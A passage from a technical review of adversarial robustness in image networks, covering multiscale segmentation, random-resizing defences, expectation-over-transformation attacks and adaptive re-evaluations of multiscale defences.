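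The coarse perturbations from an iterated attack at half size also do no measurable damage at full size, which supports the idea that the branches respond to patterns of different sizes. Closer scales share more weaknesses, and the attack at 75% size reduces the full-size branch's accuracy to 79.0%.

One-step perturbations transfer to the merged network much better than iterated ones. At full size, the one-step attack reduces the merged network's accuracy to 62.3%, compared with 91.9% for the iterated attack. Iterated attacks seem to fit the branch they are computed on more closely, which is similar to how they often transfer poorly between different networks.

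Arnab and colleagues describe the merged network as the most robust to perturbations from single-scale networks, but this depends on which scale the attacker picks. Under a one-step attack at half size, the merged network scores 83.7%, while the full-size branch alone scores 93.6%. Merging helps when the attacker's scale is unknown, but the merged network always includes the branch under attack.

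### An attacker who uses all three scales

An attacker can still compute the gradient through this design. Resizing is linear, so we can write it as a matrix R. If the gradient at the resized copy is g, the gradient at the original image is Rᵀg. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an attacker can treat a transformation such as cropping or rescaling, together with the network, as one larger network. For Deeplab v2, the attacker adds up the gradients from the three branches.

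The iterated version of this attack leaves the merged network with 21.5% of its clean score, while the full-size branch keeps 15.5% under its own attack. This gain of 6 points compares with 15 points under the one-step attack (53.1% against 37.7%). A single perturbation also damages all three branches, leaving them with 20.0%, 20.4% and 16.8% of their clean scores, at most 2.5 points more than the perturbations made for each branch alone.

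If the gradients of the three branches, one for each scale, are unrelated and equally large, one step along the sign of their sum has about 1/√3, or 58%, of the effect on each branch that a step aimed at that branch alone would have. By this rough calculation, an attacker would need a budget about 1.7 times as large to do the same damage.

The published scores agree fairly well with this. The table gives the percentage of the clean score that remains under whichever of the four attacks does the most damage. These percentages come from the published IoU scores, so they differ slightly from the ratios above.

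| ε | 100% only | All three merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 82.4 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 73.2 |
| 2 | 43.9 | 55.3 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 40.1 |
| 8 | 15.4 | 21.0 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| 32 | 7.2 | 9.6 |

The gain peaks at 14 points at ε = 1 and falls to about two at ε = 16. At almost every budget, the merged network retains slightly less accuracy than the single-scale network does at half that budget. Merging therefore helps about as much as cutting the attacker's budget by a little under half.

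That is a real advantage if these attacks are close to the best possible, but they probably aren't. The iterated attacks took only two steps at ε = 1, and at that budget Croce and colleagues reduced the performance of a more recent network with standard training almost to zero. If Deeplab v2 is similarly fragile, an attacker with ε = 8 has a far larger budget than needed, and halving it would make no difference.

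### Averaging the branches

Arnab and colleagues also tested a version that averages the three sets of scores instead of taking the highest. Its results depend heavily on the attack. All figures are IoU ratios, in percent, at ε = 8.

| Attack | 100% only | Three scales averaged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step untargeted | 37.7 | 51.6 | 13.9 |
| One-step targeted | 35.1 | 38.2 | 3.1 |
| Iterated untargeted | 18.6 | 37.7 | 19.1 |
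| Iterated targeted | 15.5 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

The 19-point gain under the iterated untargeted attack is misleading, because the targeted attack found perturbations within the same budget that reduce the score to only 16.7%. The untargeted attack must have missed them. This resembles the CRF's pattern of helping only against untargeted attacks, though nobody measured whether merging scales makes the network more confident.

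The gain of 1.2 points may instead be an underestimate. Arnab and colleagues tested the averaged network's iterated targeted perturbations on the full-size branch alone, which kept 9.6% of its clean score. Under its own white-box attack, the branch kept 15.5%. A transferred perturbation should not do more damage than a white-box one, so the ten-step attack on the single-scale network had not found the worst perturbation.

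Averaging gains 7 points instead of 1.2 when measured against 9.6%. But a better attack would presumably lower the averaged network's score too, so these experiments don't determine the gain any more precisely.

### Is it the training or the scales?

Deeplab v2 is trained with all three scales, so the training itself might make it more robust. To check this, Arnab and colleagues took an FCN8 with VGG-16 that had been trained only at full size, ran it at three scales at test time, and merged the results.

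Under an iterated targeted attack at full size, FCN8 kept 15.3% at full size, 96.9% at half size and 85.2% after merging. When the attacker used all three scales, the merged FCN8 kept 20.0%, 4.7 points more than the full-size version. Under the one-step untargeted attack, it kept 47.8%, compared with 28.9% for the full-size version.

The effect therefore requires neither multiscale training nor a residual backbone. Arnab and colleagues take this as evidence that scale variance is the cause. That seems likely, although the control rules out only multiscale training as the cause. A more direct test would be to train networks whose predictions change less when the image is resized and see whether perturbations transfer better between scales.

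Merging scales also makes a network a better source of transferable perturbations. Iterated targeted perturbations from full-size Deeplab v2 left FCN8 with 84.9% of its score using VGG-16 and 80.3% using ResNet-101. Perturbations from the version that merges scales lowered these figures to 78.5% and 74.1%. The diverse-inputs method for transfer attacks uses the same effect, since its random transformations include resizing.

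### Choosing the size at random

A defender can also keep the attacker from knowing the scale. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed resizing each image at random before classifying it. The paper's classifiers normally take images 299 pixels wide. The defence resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide. There are 12,528 possible combinations of width and position. The defence needs no retraining, and it lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points on images that the classifiers had labelled correctly without it.

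The tests of the defence used three kinds of attacker. One knew nothing of the randomisation, one used a single fixed pattern, and one computed each perturbation over 21 patterns covering five sizes. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 with the defence, in percent. FGSM can change each pixel value by up to 10 brightness levels, while DeepFool and C&W have no fixed limit and search for a small perturbation that works.

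| Attack | Unaware attacker | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| C&W | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

Even enlarging an image from 330 to 331 pixels raised the accuracy of Inception v3 under C&W from 2.6% to 97.8%. The choice of attack explains part of this gain, so it is weaker evidence for the scale hypothesis than its size suggests. Images perturbed by DeepFool and C&W may lie only just beyond a decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push them back. FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget, and the same enlargement raised accuracy under it only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

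In a 2017 competition, the defence combined with an adversarially trained network came second of 107 entries, scoring 0.924 across 156 attacks. The same network without the defence scored 0.773.

Accuracy fell sharply as the attacker considered more patterns, which suggests that an attacker who considered all of them might succeed. Xie and colleagues dismissed that attack as "computationally impossible" because a single perturbation would have to fool the network under all 12,528 patterns.

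### Averaging the gradient over transformations

An attacker doesn't have to go through every pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had introduced a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation that works on average over a whole range of transformations. Let t be a transformation drawn at random, f the network and L the loss. The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

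∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y), for i = 1 to k.

The attacker then takes a PGD step along the sign of this average and draws new transformations for the next step, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a fixed set of patterns. The error of each estimate shrinks as 1/√k, regardless of how many transformations are possible.

The 21-pattern attack was much less effective on new patterns. Under C&W, Inception v3 correctly classified 0.6% of the attacked images on the 21 known patterns and 62.9% on new ones.

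In their 2018 study of masked gradients, Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random resizing at ε = 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. Inception v3's accuracy fell to 0.0%, from a low of 32.8% in the original tests. The attack also made the network give the wrong label they had chosen for every image, even though they counted a success only if the network erred on all ten random patterns. They defeated an earlier defence based on random cropping and rescaling in the same way.

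EOT came from a debate about physical objects. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that perturbed road signs pose little danger to self-driving cars, because a perturbation works only from a small range of distances. This is the same scale effect, since a sign looks smaller from further away. They left open whether anyone could make a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions.

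Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images. On average, a perturbation produced the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. The team also 3D-printed a turtle with a perturbed surface, which a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints.

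These perturbations had no fixed limit per pixel, and a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change. Randomisation can therefore still force an informed attacker to use a larger perturbation. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) measured this effect for several defences on 100 ImageNet images. Informed attacks produced high-confidence errors against every deterministic defence with a distortion below 0.02, but needed more than 0.025 or 0.035 against two randomised defences, depending on how much randomness the defences used. Neither of these was random resizing, so the size of the effect may differ there.

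### JPEG compression, blur and colour changes

If scale matters only because networks are not invariant to it, other transformations should have the same effect. Arnab and colleagues tested four on the merged Deeplab v2: JPEG compression at a random quality between 50% and 100%, Gaussian blur of random strength, random shifts of hue, saturation and brightness, and conversion to grey with random weights for the three colours. None changed the IoU on clean images by more than about two points.

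They then compared an attacker who ignored the transformation with an informed one who averaged the gradient over ten random draws of it. JPEG compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so the informed attacker ran the real compression forwards but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. The figures below are IoU scores in percent, not IoU ratios, under the iterated targeted attack at ε = 8. The score on clean images is 73.9%.

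| Transformation | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker | Lowest score from any attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Colour shifts | 33.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Random grey | 25.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

JPEG compression adds 32 points and blur adds 28 against an unaware attacker, but only 4 and 3 against an informed one. Colour shifts add almost nothing against the informed attacker, and converting the input to grey makes the network slightly worse.

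The last column shows that some informed attacks were weaker than they could have been. The unprotected network scored 11.6% against perturbations designed to survive JPEG compression and 15.5% against the ordinary white-box attack. Perturbations designed for colour shifts lowered the JPEG-protected network's score more than those designed for JPEG. If we compare the lowest scores instead, JPEG gains 6 points and blur gains 7. On either comparison, most of the apparent protection disappears when the attacker knows about the transformation.

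Keeping the transformation secret gives limited protection. An attack prepared for JPEG compression works poorly if the defender converts images to grey, leaving an IoU of 50.0%. But an attack prepared for random grey works well whichever option the defender chooses, leaving an IoU between 13.6% and 24.4%.

Arnab and colleagues don't know why the grey perturbations carry over so well. One possible reason is that the gradient through a grey image has mostly the same sign in all three colour channels, so the perturbation changes brightness more than colour. JPEG compression preserves brightness better than colour, and moderate colour shifts leave much of the brightness intact.

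They also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. An attacker using EOT doesn't need to know the random draw made for each image, so the draw doesn't act as a key.

### Later tests

Most results since 2018 suggest that resizing and similar transformations protect against attackers who don't know about the defense but do little against those who do. In segmentation, *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) used scale to detect attacks rather than resist them. A network's output changes more with scale on a perturbed image than on a clean one, so a large change suggests an attack. This check worked well on Cityscapes, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker took it into account. A check based on spatial consistency,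 which doesn't rely on resizing, still detected nearly all the attacks.

In 2021, however, Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with EOT at ε = 4/255, and their perturbations survived every transformation they tested except cropping and rescaling. Both results may be right, since the 2018 attack had twice the perturbation budget, but a longer attack with more draws might also have overcome cropping and rescaling.

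*DRIFT* (2025) tested several defences with 40-step adaptive PGD and AutoAttack, also at ε = 4/255. With JPEG compression or BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations, accuracy fell close to zero on all four networks, two of which were vision transformers. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its developers had a reason to want the others to fail, but the result agrees with the earlier ones.

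Attackers have also adopted multiscale processing. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) computes each step of a transfer attack over an image pyramid, a set of smoothed copies at decreasing sizes. Each level below the original adds three copies, one with fewer rows, one with fewer columns and one with fewer of both. The resulting perturbations transfer better to defended networks, including those that use random resizing and padding. A defense that relies on attackers ignoring scale therefore protects less than it did in 2017, even against attackers with no access to the network.

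Resizing can help the attacker, but according to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), random resizing makes transfer attacks less effective when the source network is robust.

Defenders still propose random resizing. *MOAT* (2026) uses it against attacks meant to slow down a vision transformer, and argues that an adaptive attacker would need EOT, which takes many more gradient computations. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument in 2018, on the grounds that a defence does not make a network more robust if it only makes a successful attack take ten seconds instead of one.

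Apparently no one has tested the merged Deeplab v2 against the stronger segmentation attacks, so the six-point gain of 2017 remains the best direct estimate of its benefit against an informed attacker. The three copies together have about 1.8 times as many pixels as the full-size image, so running those attacks through all three branches would take a little under twice the computation of a full-size test. Networks that combine several resolutions internally are a separate case, and *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes some of the attacks on them.

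## Combining features of several scales inside the network

The multiscale version of Deeplab v2 runs a whole network on each resized copy of the image. Other networks combine features of several scales internally to make a single prediction. With standard training, these designs have helped mainly against small perturbations, and the most ambitious of them lost most of its apparent robustness under an adaptive attack. With adversarial training, they still give gains of one or two percentage points, though some of these gains require a lot of computation.

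### What an attacker has to disturb

Deeplab v2 also uses atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), which applies filters of different reach in parallel. An atrous 3×3 filter has nine weights, like an ordinary one, but reads values r positions apart and so spans 2r + 1 positions. Deeplab v2 applies four of these filters to the backbone's last feature map, with r = 6, 12, 18 and 24 (spans of 13, 25, 37 and 49 positions), and adds up their scores. An attacker has to shift the sum of the four scores, but all four filters read the same feature map, so a perturbation that distorts this map affects all of them.

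A feature pyramid combines the maps of decreasing resolution that a backbone already produces. It enlarges the coarsest map, which contains the most information about what the objects are, adds it to the next finer map, and repeats this down to the finest. An attacker who disturbs the coarsest map therefore disturbs every level. The finer maps add information, but the perturbation also passes through the earlier backbone layers that produce them.

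In a multigrid network, every layer holds maps at several resolutions, and each map receives input from maps at its own and neighbouring resolutions in the previous layer. An attacker has to disturb coarse and fine maps consistently, because an undisturbed coarse map keeps passing correct information to the finer ones. Fine maps also feed into coarser ones, so a disturbance in a fine map reaches the coarser maps within a few layers.

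Deeplab v2's three resized inputs were estimated to weaken an attack on each branch, on the assumption that the branches' gradients are unrelated. Branches that share most of their layers probably have related gradients, so they should hinder an attacker less.

The segmentation results support this. DeepLabv3 contains ASPP, PSPNet pools its features over grids of four sizes, and UPerNet includes a feature pyramid. With standard training, all three had an IoU of 0.00% under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues at ε = 8.

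### Corrupted images and gradual changes

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested two multiscale classifiers, a multigrid network and MSDNet, on ImageNet photographs altered in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression. MSDNet's layers are densely connected, like DenseNet's. For each kind of corruption, they added up a network's error rates at five levels of severity and divided the total by AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 kinds, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

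| Network | Error on clean images (%) | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| MSDNet | 24.6 | 73.6 |
| Multigrid network | 24.6 | 73.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 |

The multiscale networks resisted corruption better than ResNet-50, although they made slightly more errors on clean images. The multigrid network did especially well on noise. But DenseNet-121 resisted corruption equally well without a multiscale design, and ResNeXt-50 did better than either multiscale network. MSDNet's gain may therefore come from its dense connections.

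A companion test measured how often the predicted label changed over sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image gradually tilts, shifts, brightens or changes in some other way. The multiscale networks had no noticeable advantage on this test. VGG networks were sometimes at least as stable as ResNets. Batch normalisation made VGG-19 less stable, even though it reduced the corruption error.

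Neither test is adversarial, because both use the same changes for every network and do not target each network's weaknesses. A network that averages out random noise at its coarse scales may still respond strongly to a pattern designed to remain after averaging.

### Fixations and receptive fields

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) tested a multiscale design against gradient attacks. They imitated two features of primate vision. The eye samples an image densely around the point it is looking at (the fixation point) and more sparsely further out. In the "retinal fixations" model, an ordinary ResNet receives an image resampled this way. The visual cortex also has cells with receptive fields of several sizes at each position, so the "cortical fixations" model cuts out four squares around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160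 and 240 pixels wide, and resizes them all to 40 pixels. Each goes through its own small ResNet, and a final layer combines the four sets of features. Together, the four branches need about as much computation as one standard ResNet.

Both models average their scores over five fixation points. To check whether this averaging was enough by itself, Vuyyuru and colleagues also tested a "coarse fixations" model, which applies a standard network to five ordinary crops. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images.

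| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 10 classes | ImageNet, 100 classes | ImageNet, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 88.1 | 89.4 | 76.8 | 59.5 |
| Coarse fixations | 87.7 | 91.2 | 78.4 | 61.3 |
| Retinal fixations | 88.9 | 90.2 | 78.2 | 62.9 |
| Cortical fixations | 85.2 | 88.6 | 73.6 | 56.3 |

Under PGD with ε up to 0.02 (about five brightness levels), the two biological models were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the better of the two baselines, though in some tests they were almost no more accurate. This advantage disappeared at larger ε. On CIFAR-10, every model without adversarial training had about zero accuracy at ε = 0.05, and an adversarially trained network from earlier work was more robust than all of them.

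The gains at small budgets seem to be real. Most of the attacks took only five steps, but using up to 1,000 smaller steps lowered accuracy only slightly more. The models also showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking: PGD was at least as effective as FGSM, white-box attacks were more effective than transfer attacks, and accuracy fell to zero when the budget was large enough. However, the tests did not include AutoAttack, and most of them used ten ImageNet classes chosen to look different from one another. Such classes are harder to confuse than the full thousand, so the budgets these models withstood are weak evidence of how robust ordinary ImageNet classifiers would be.

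Vuyyuru and colleagues also removed parts of the cortical model to see which mattered. When all four branches received the same scale, the model was no more robust than the baseline, and blurring the image helped only slightly. The branch with the widest view, used alone, was more robust than the baseline but less robust than the full model. Part of the gain therefore comes from relying on large features, and the rest apparently from combining scales.

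The gain may be limited to small budgets because of how shrinking affects perturbations. Reducing a 240-pixel square to a 40-pixel one roughly averages each 6×6 block, which shrinks a random perturbation to about a sixth of its size. Averaging doesn't weaken a perturbation in the low-resolution branch if it changes all the pixel values in a block by the same amount, but such a coarse pattern may be less effective in the branch with the finest view. The attacker has to compromise between the branches, which is easier with a larger budget.

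### Working from coarse to fine

Ordinary convolutional networks start at full resolution and reduce it layer by layer. *Top-Down Networks* (Lelekas, Tömen and colleagues, 2020) reverses this order. Its networks start with a blurred, shrunken copy of the image, then repeatedly enlarge the features and merge them with a sharper copy until they reach full resolution. This order is meant to keep fine-grained perturbations out until the network has extracted the image's coarse features.

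Most of these networks were more robust than their conventional counterparts to random noise, blur and the pointwise attack, which changes individual pixels. They were no more robust to small rotations and shifts. The attacks reported in the main experiments did not use gradients, so the results show little about white-box attacks. Some pairs also differed greatly in size. The coarse-to-fine version of one CIFAR-10 network had 3.4 million parameters, while the original had 0.97 million. The ResNet pair was closer, with 528,000 and 468,000.

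Accuracy on clean images also differed. In a master's thesis with the same title, Lelekas (2020) reports about 83% on CIFAR-10 for the coarse-to-fine ResNet, 5.7 points below the original. The network's last block had only 16 channels, so the final decision was based on 16 numbers. Doubling the number of channels in that block raised accuracy to about 87%.

Lelekas, Tömen and colleagues tested whether an attacker has to disturb all the scales. They fed perturbed images to only one of a network's three inputs and clean copies to the other two. The middle-resolution input was the most vulnerable on handwritten digits, while the full-resolution input was the most vulnerable on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Perturbed fine detail can thus still fool the network, even though it enters late and the coarser inputs are clean.

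### Stacked resolutions and a vote between layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines several image scales with several network depths, and reports robustness close to that of the best adversarially trained networks without using adversarial training. The method shrinks a 32×32 CIFAR image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges the copies again, and stacks all four versions as 12 input channels of a ResNet-152. It also adds random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour. Since every version contains the same image, an attacker has to find a pattern that works at all four resolutions and survives the noise.

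The method also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 at its output, the attack fooled only the last few layers, and most intermediate layers still represented the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers also mostly affected only nearby layers. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

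CrossMax limits the influence of any single layer. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 3), (4, 3) and (1, 9), and an attack caused the last pair. Averaging gives dog 5.0 and cat 3.3, so dog wins. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−8, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which is already zero for both classes here. Finally, it takes a lower-ranked score for each class. If it takes the second-highest, cat gets 0 and dog gets −1, so cat wins. The released code takes the third-highest score across many layers.

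The table shows the published results, in percent, for CIFAR images under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks, at ε = 8/255. None of these networks had adversarial training.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked resolutions only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| With CrossMax over layers | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
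| Three such networks combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

The best public leaderboard scores at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the combined networks' scores to 78.1% and 51.3%.

The accuracies recorded during the attacks were lower. With stacked resolutions alone on CIFAR-10, the network classified 21.9% of images correctly, about half the headline figure of 41.4%. The higher figure apparently comes from passing the attacked images through the network again with new random noise, after which some are classified correctly. That is a fair estimate of how often a single attempt fails, but an attacker who can try the same image several times would succeed more often.

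When Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised an image towards a class without limiting the change, the result looked like that class to a person. This gave them another reason for confidence, because robust networks often have this property and it suggested that the gradients were informative.

### What the first evaluation missed

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it adaptively. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, on 100 test images at ε = 8/255. Each attack in rows four to six adds to the one in the row above.

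| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result when combined with a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness because the defence masks its gradients in two ways. First, the random noise makes the loss fluctuate so much that a gradient from a single draw is unreliable. Averaging over as many as 100 draws smooths out most of this fluctuation.

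The other is CrossMax. Each class's final score depends on only a few layers, and which layers they are can change from step to step, so an attacker may learn little about the rest from the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations against that version, and used them on the real defence. This produced the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. CRF-RNN, the segmentation network that masked its gradients, was also more vulnerable to perturbations transferred from other networks than to those computed on it directly.

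An existing test could have revealed the problem earlier. It retrains the final layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack used in the original evaluation found it in only 60% of cases. Gradients that produce recognisable images are not enough to show that a defence is robust, since this defence had them and still lost most of its robustness.

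The first version of the re-evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so after 20 rounds a pixel value could have changed by up to 160/255. Fort found the mistake and describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

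Fort also ran his own attack, within the proper budget, on a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of ResNet-152. The defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which he calls a preliminary result. He argues that some successful attacks change what an image shows. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the network that an attacked house was a road and an attacked sea was a mountain. These were two selected images, so they do not show how often this happens. In Zhang and colleagues' published examples, some perturbations were recognisable and others were not.

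A robust accuracy of 11% to 14% is still more than networks with standard training usually keep at this budget, but it is an upper limit. The test also does not separate the effect of the stacked resolutions from that of the noise or the vote between layers. Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained versions because neither the models nor their training code was public. The 78% and 51% claimed for those versions come from the same AutoAttack evaluation that overestimated the robustness of the others.

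### Multiscale features under adversarial training

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares adversarially trained networks whose last feature maps differ in size. These are the maps just before the network averages each channel over all positions. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a CIFAR image to 4×4 positions. Removing one of its downsampling steps leaves 8×8 positions without adding weights.

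The argument for larger maps is that averaging cancels random changes. If a perturbation changes each of the H×W positions independently, by an amount between a and b that is zero on average, then the probability that the average changes by γ or more is at most

2·exp(−2HWγ²/(b − a)²).

If the changes lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.5, this bound is 0.27 with 4×4 positions and 0.0007 with 8×8. Max-pooling does not have this benefit, because the largest of many random changes grows with their number.

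The calculation applies to random noise, but an attacker can try to push all positions in the same direction, which makes the average change as large as the individual changes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that independence rarely holds in practice and rely on experiments instead. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Accuracy is in percent.

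| Network | Clean, standard maps | Clean, larger maps | PGD, standard maps | PGD, larger maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 70.6 | 77.3 | 36.6 | 42.0 |
| VGG-16 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 53.5 | 55.4 |

The chained networks gained the most. Some of VGG-16's disadvantage after adversarial training therefore comes from how quickly it reduces resolution, not from its lack of shortcuts. With larger feature maps, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are almost equally accurate on clean images, but ResNet-18 is still almost seven points more robust. Lower clean accuracy can't explain that gap, although differences in pooling, depth and possibly normalisation might.

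Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18's robust accuracy still rose from 49.7% to 51.2% with TRADES and from 48.7% to 49.8% with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the increases were 0.4 and 1.9 points. One of the training methods did worse with larger maps, probably because the network overfitted, until the researchers stopped training earlier.

A version of ResNet-18 with 16×16 positions has the same size as the standard network and almost the same accuracy on clean images (82.7% against 82.6%). Under PGD, it labelled 55.0% of images correctly, against 53.5% for the standard network, a gain of about 1.5 points. But by a rough count from the layer shapes, it needs about nine times as much computation as the standard network, while the 8×8 version needs about three times as much. Wide residual networks, which hold most of the records on CIFAR, already end with 8×8 maps, so changing to 8×8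 offers them nothing new.

Larger feature maps preserve detail for longer, but they do not combine scales. The redesigned residual block of Huang, Lu and colleagues is closer to a multiscale design. Each group of channels feeds into the next, so later groups have gone through more convolutions and cover a wider area, and a single block contains features at several scales. Linking the groups raised accuracy under PGD by about two points at nearly equal network size, but it also lengthens the path through the block, so the gain may come partly from depth.
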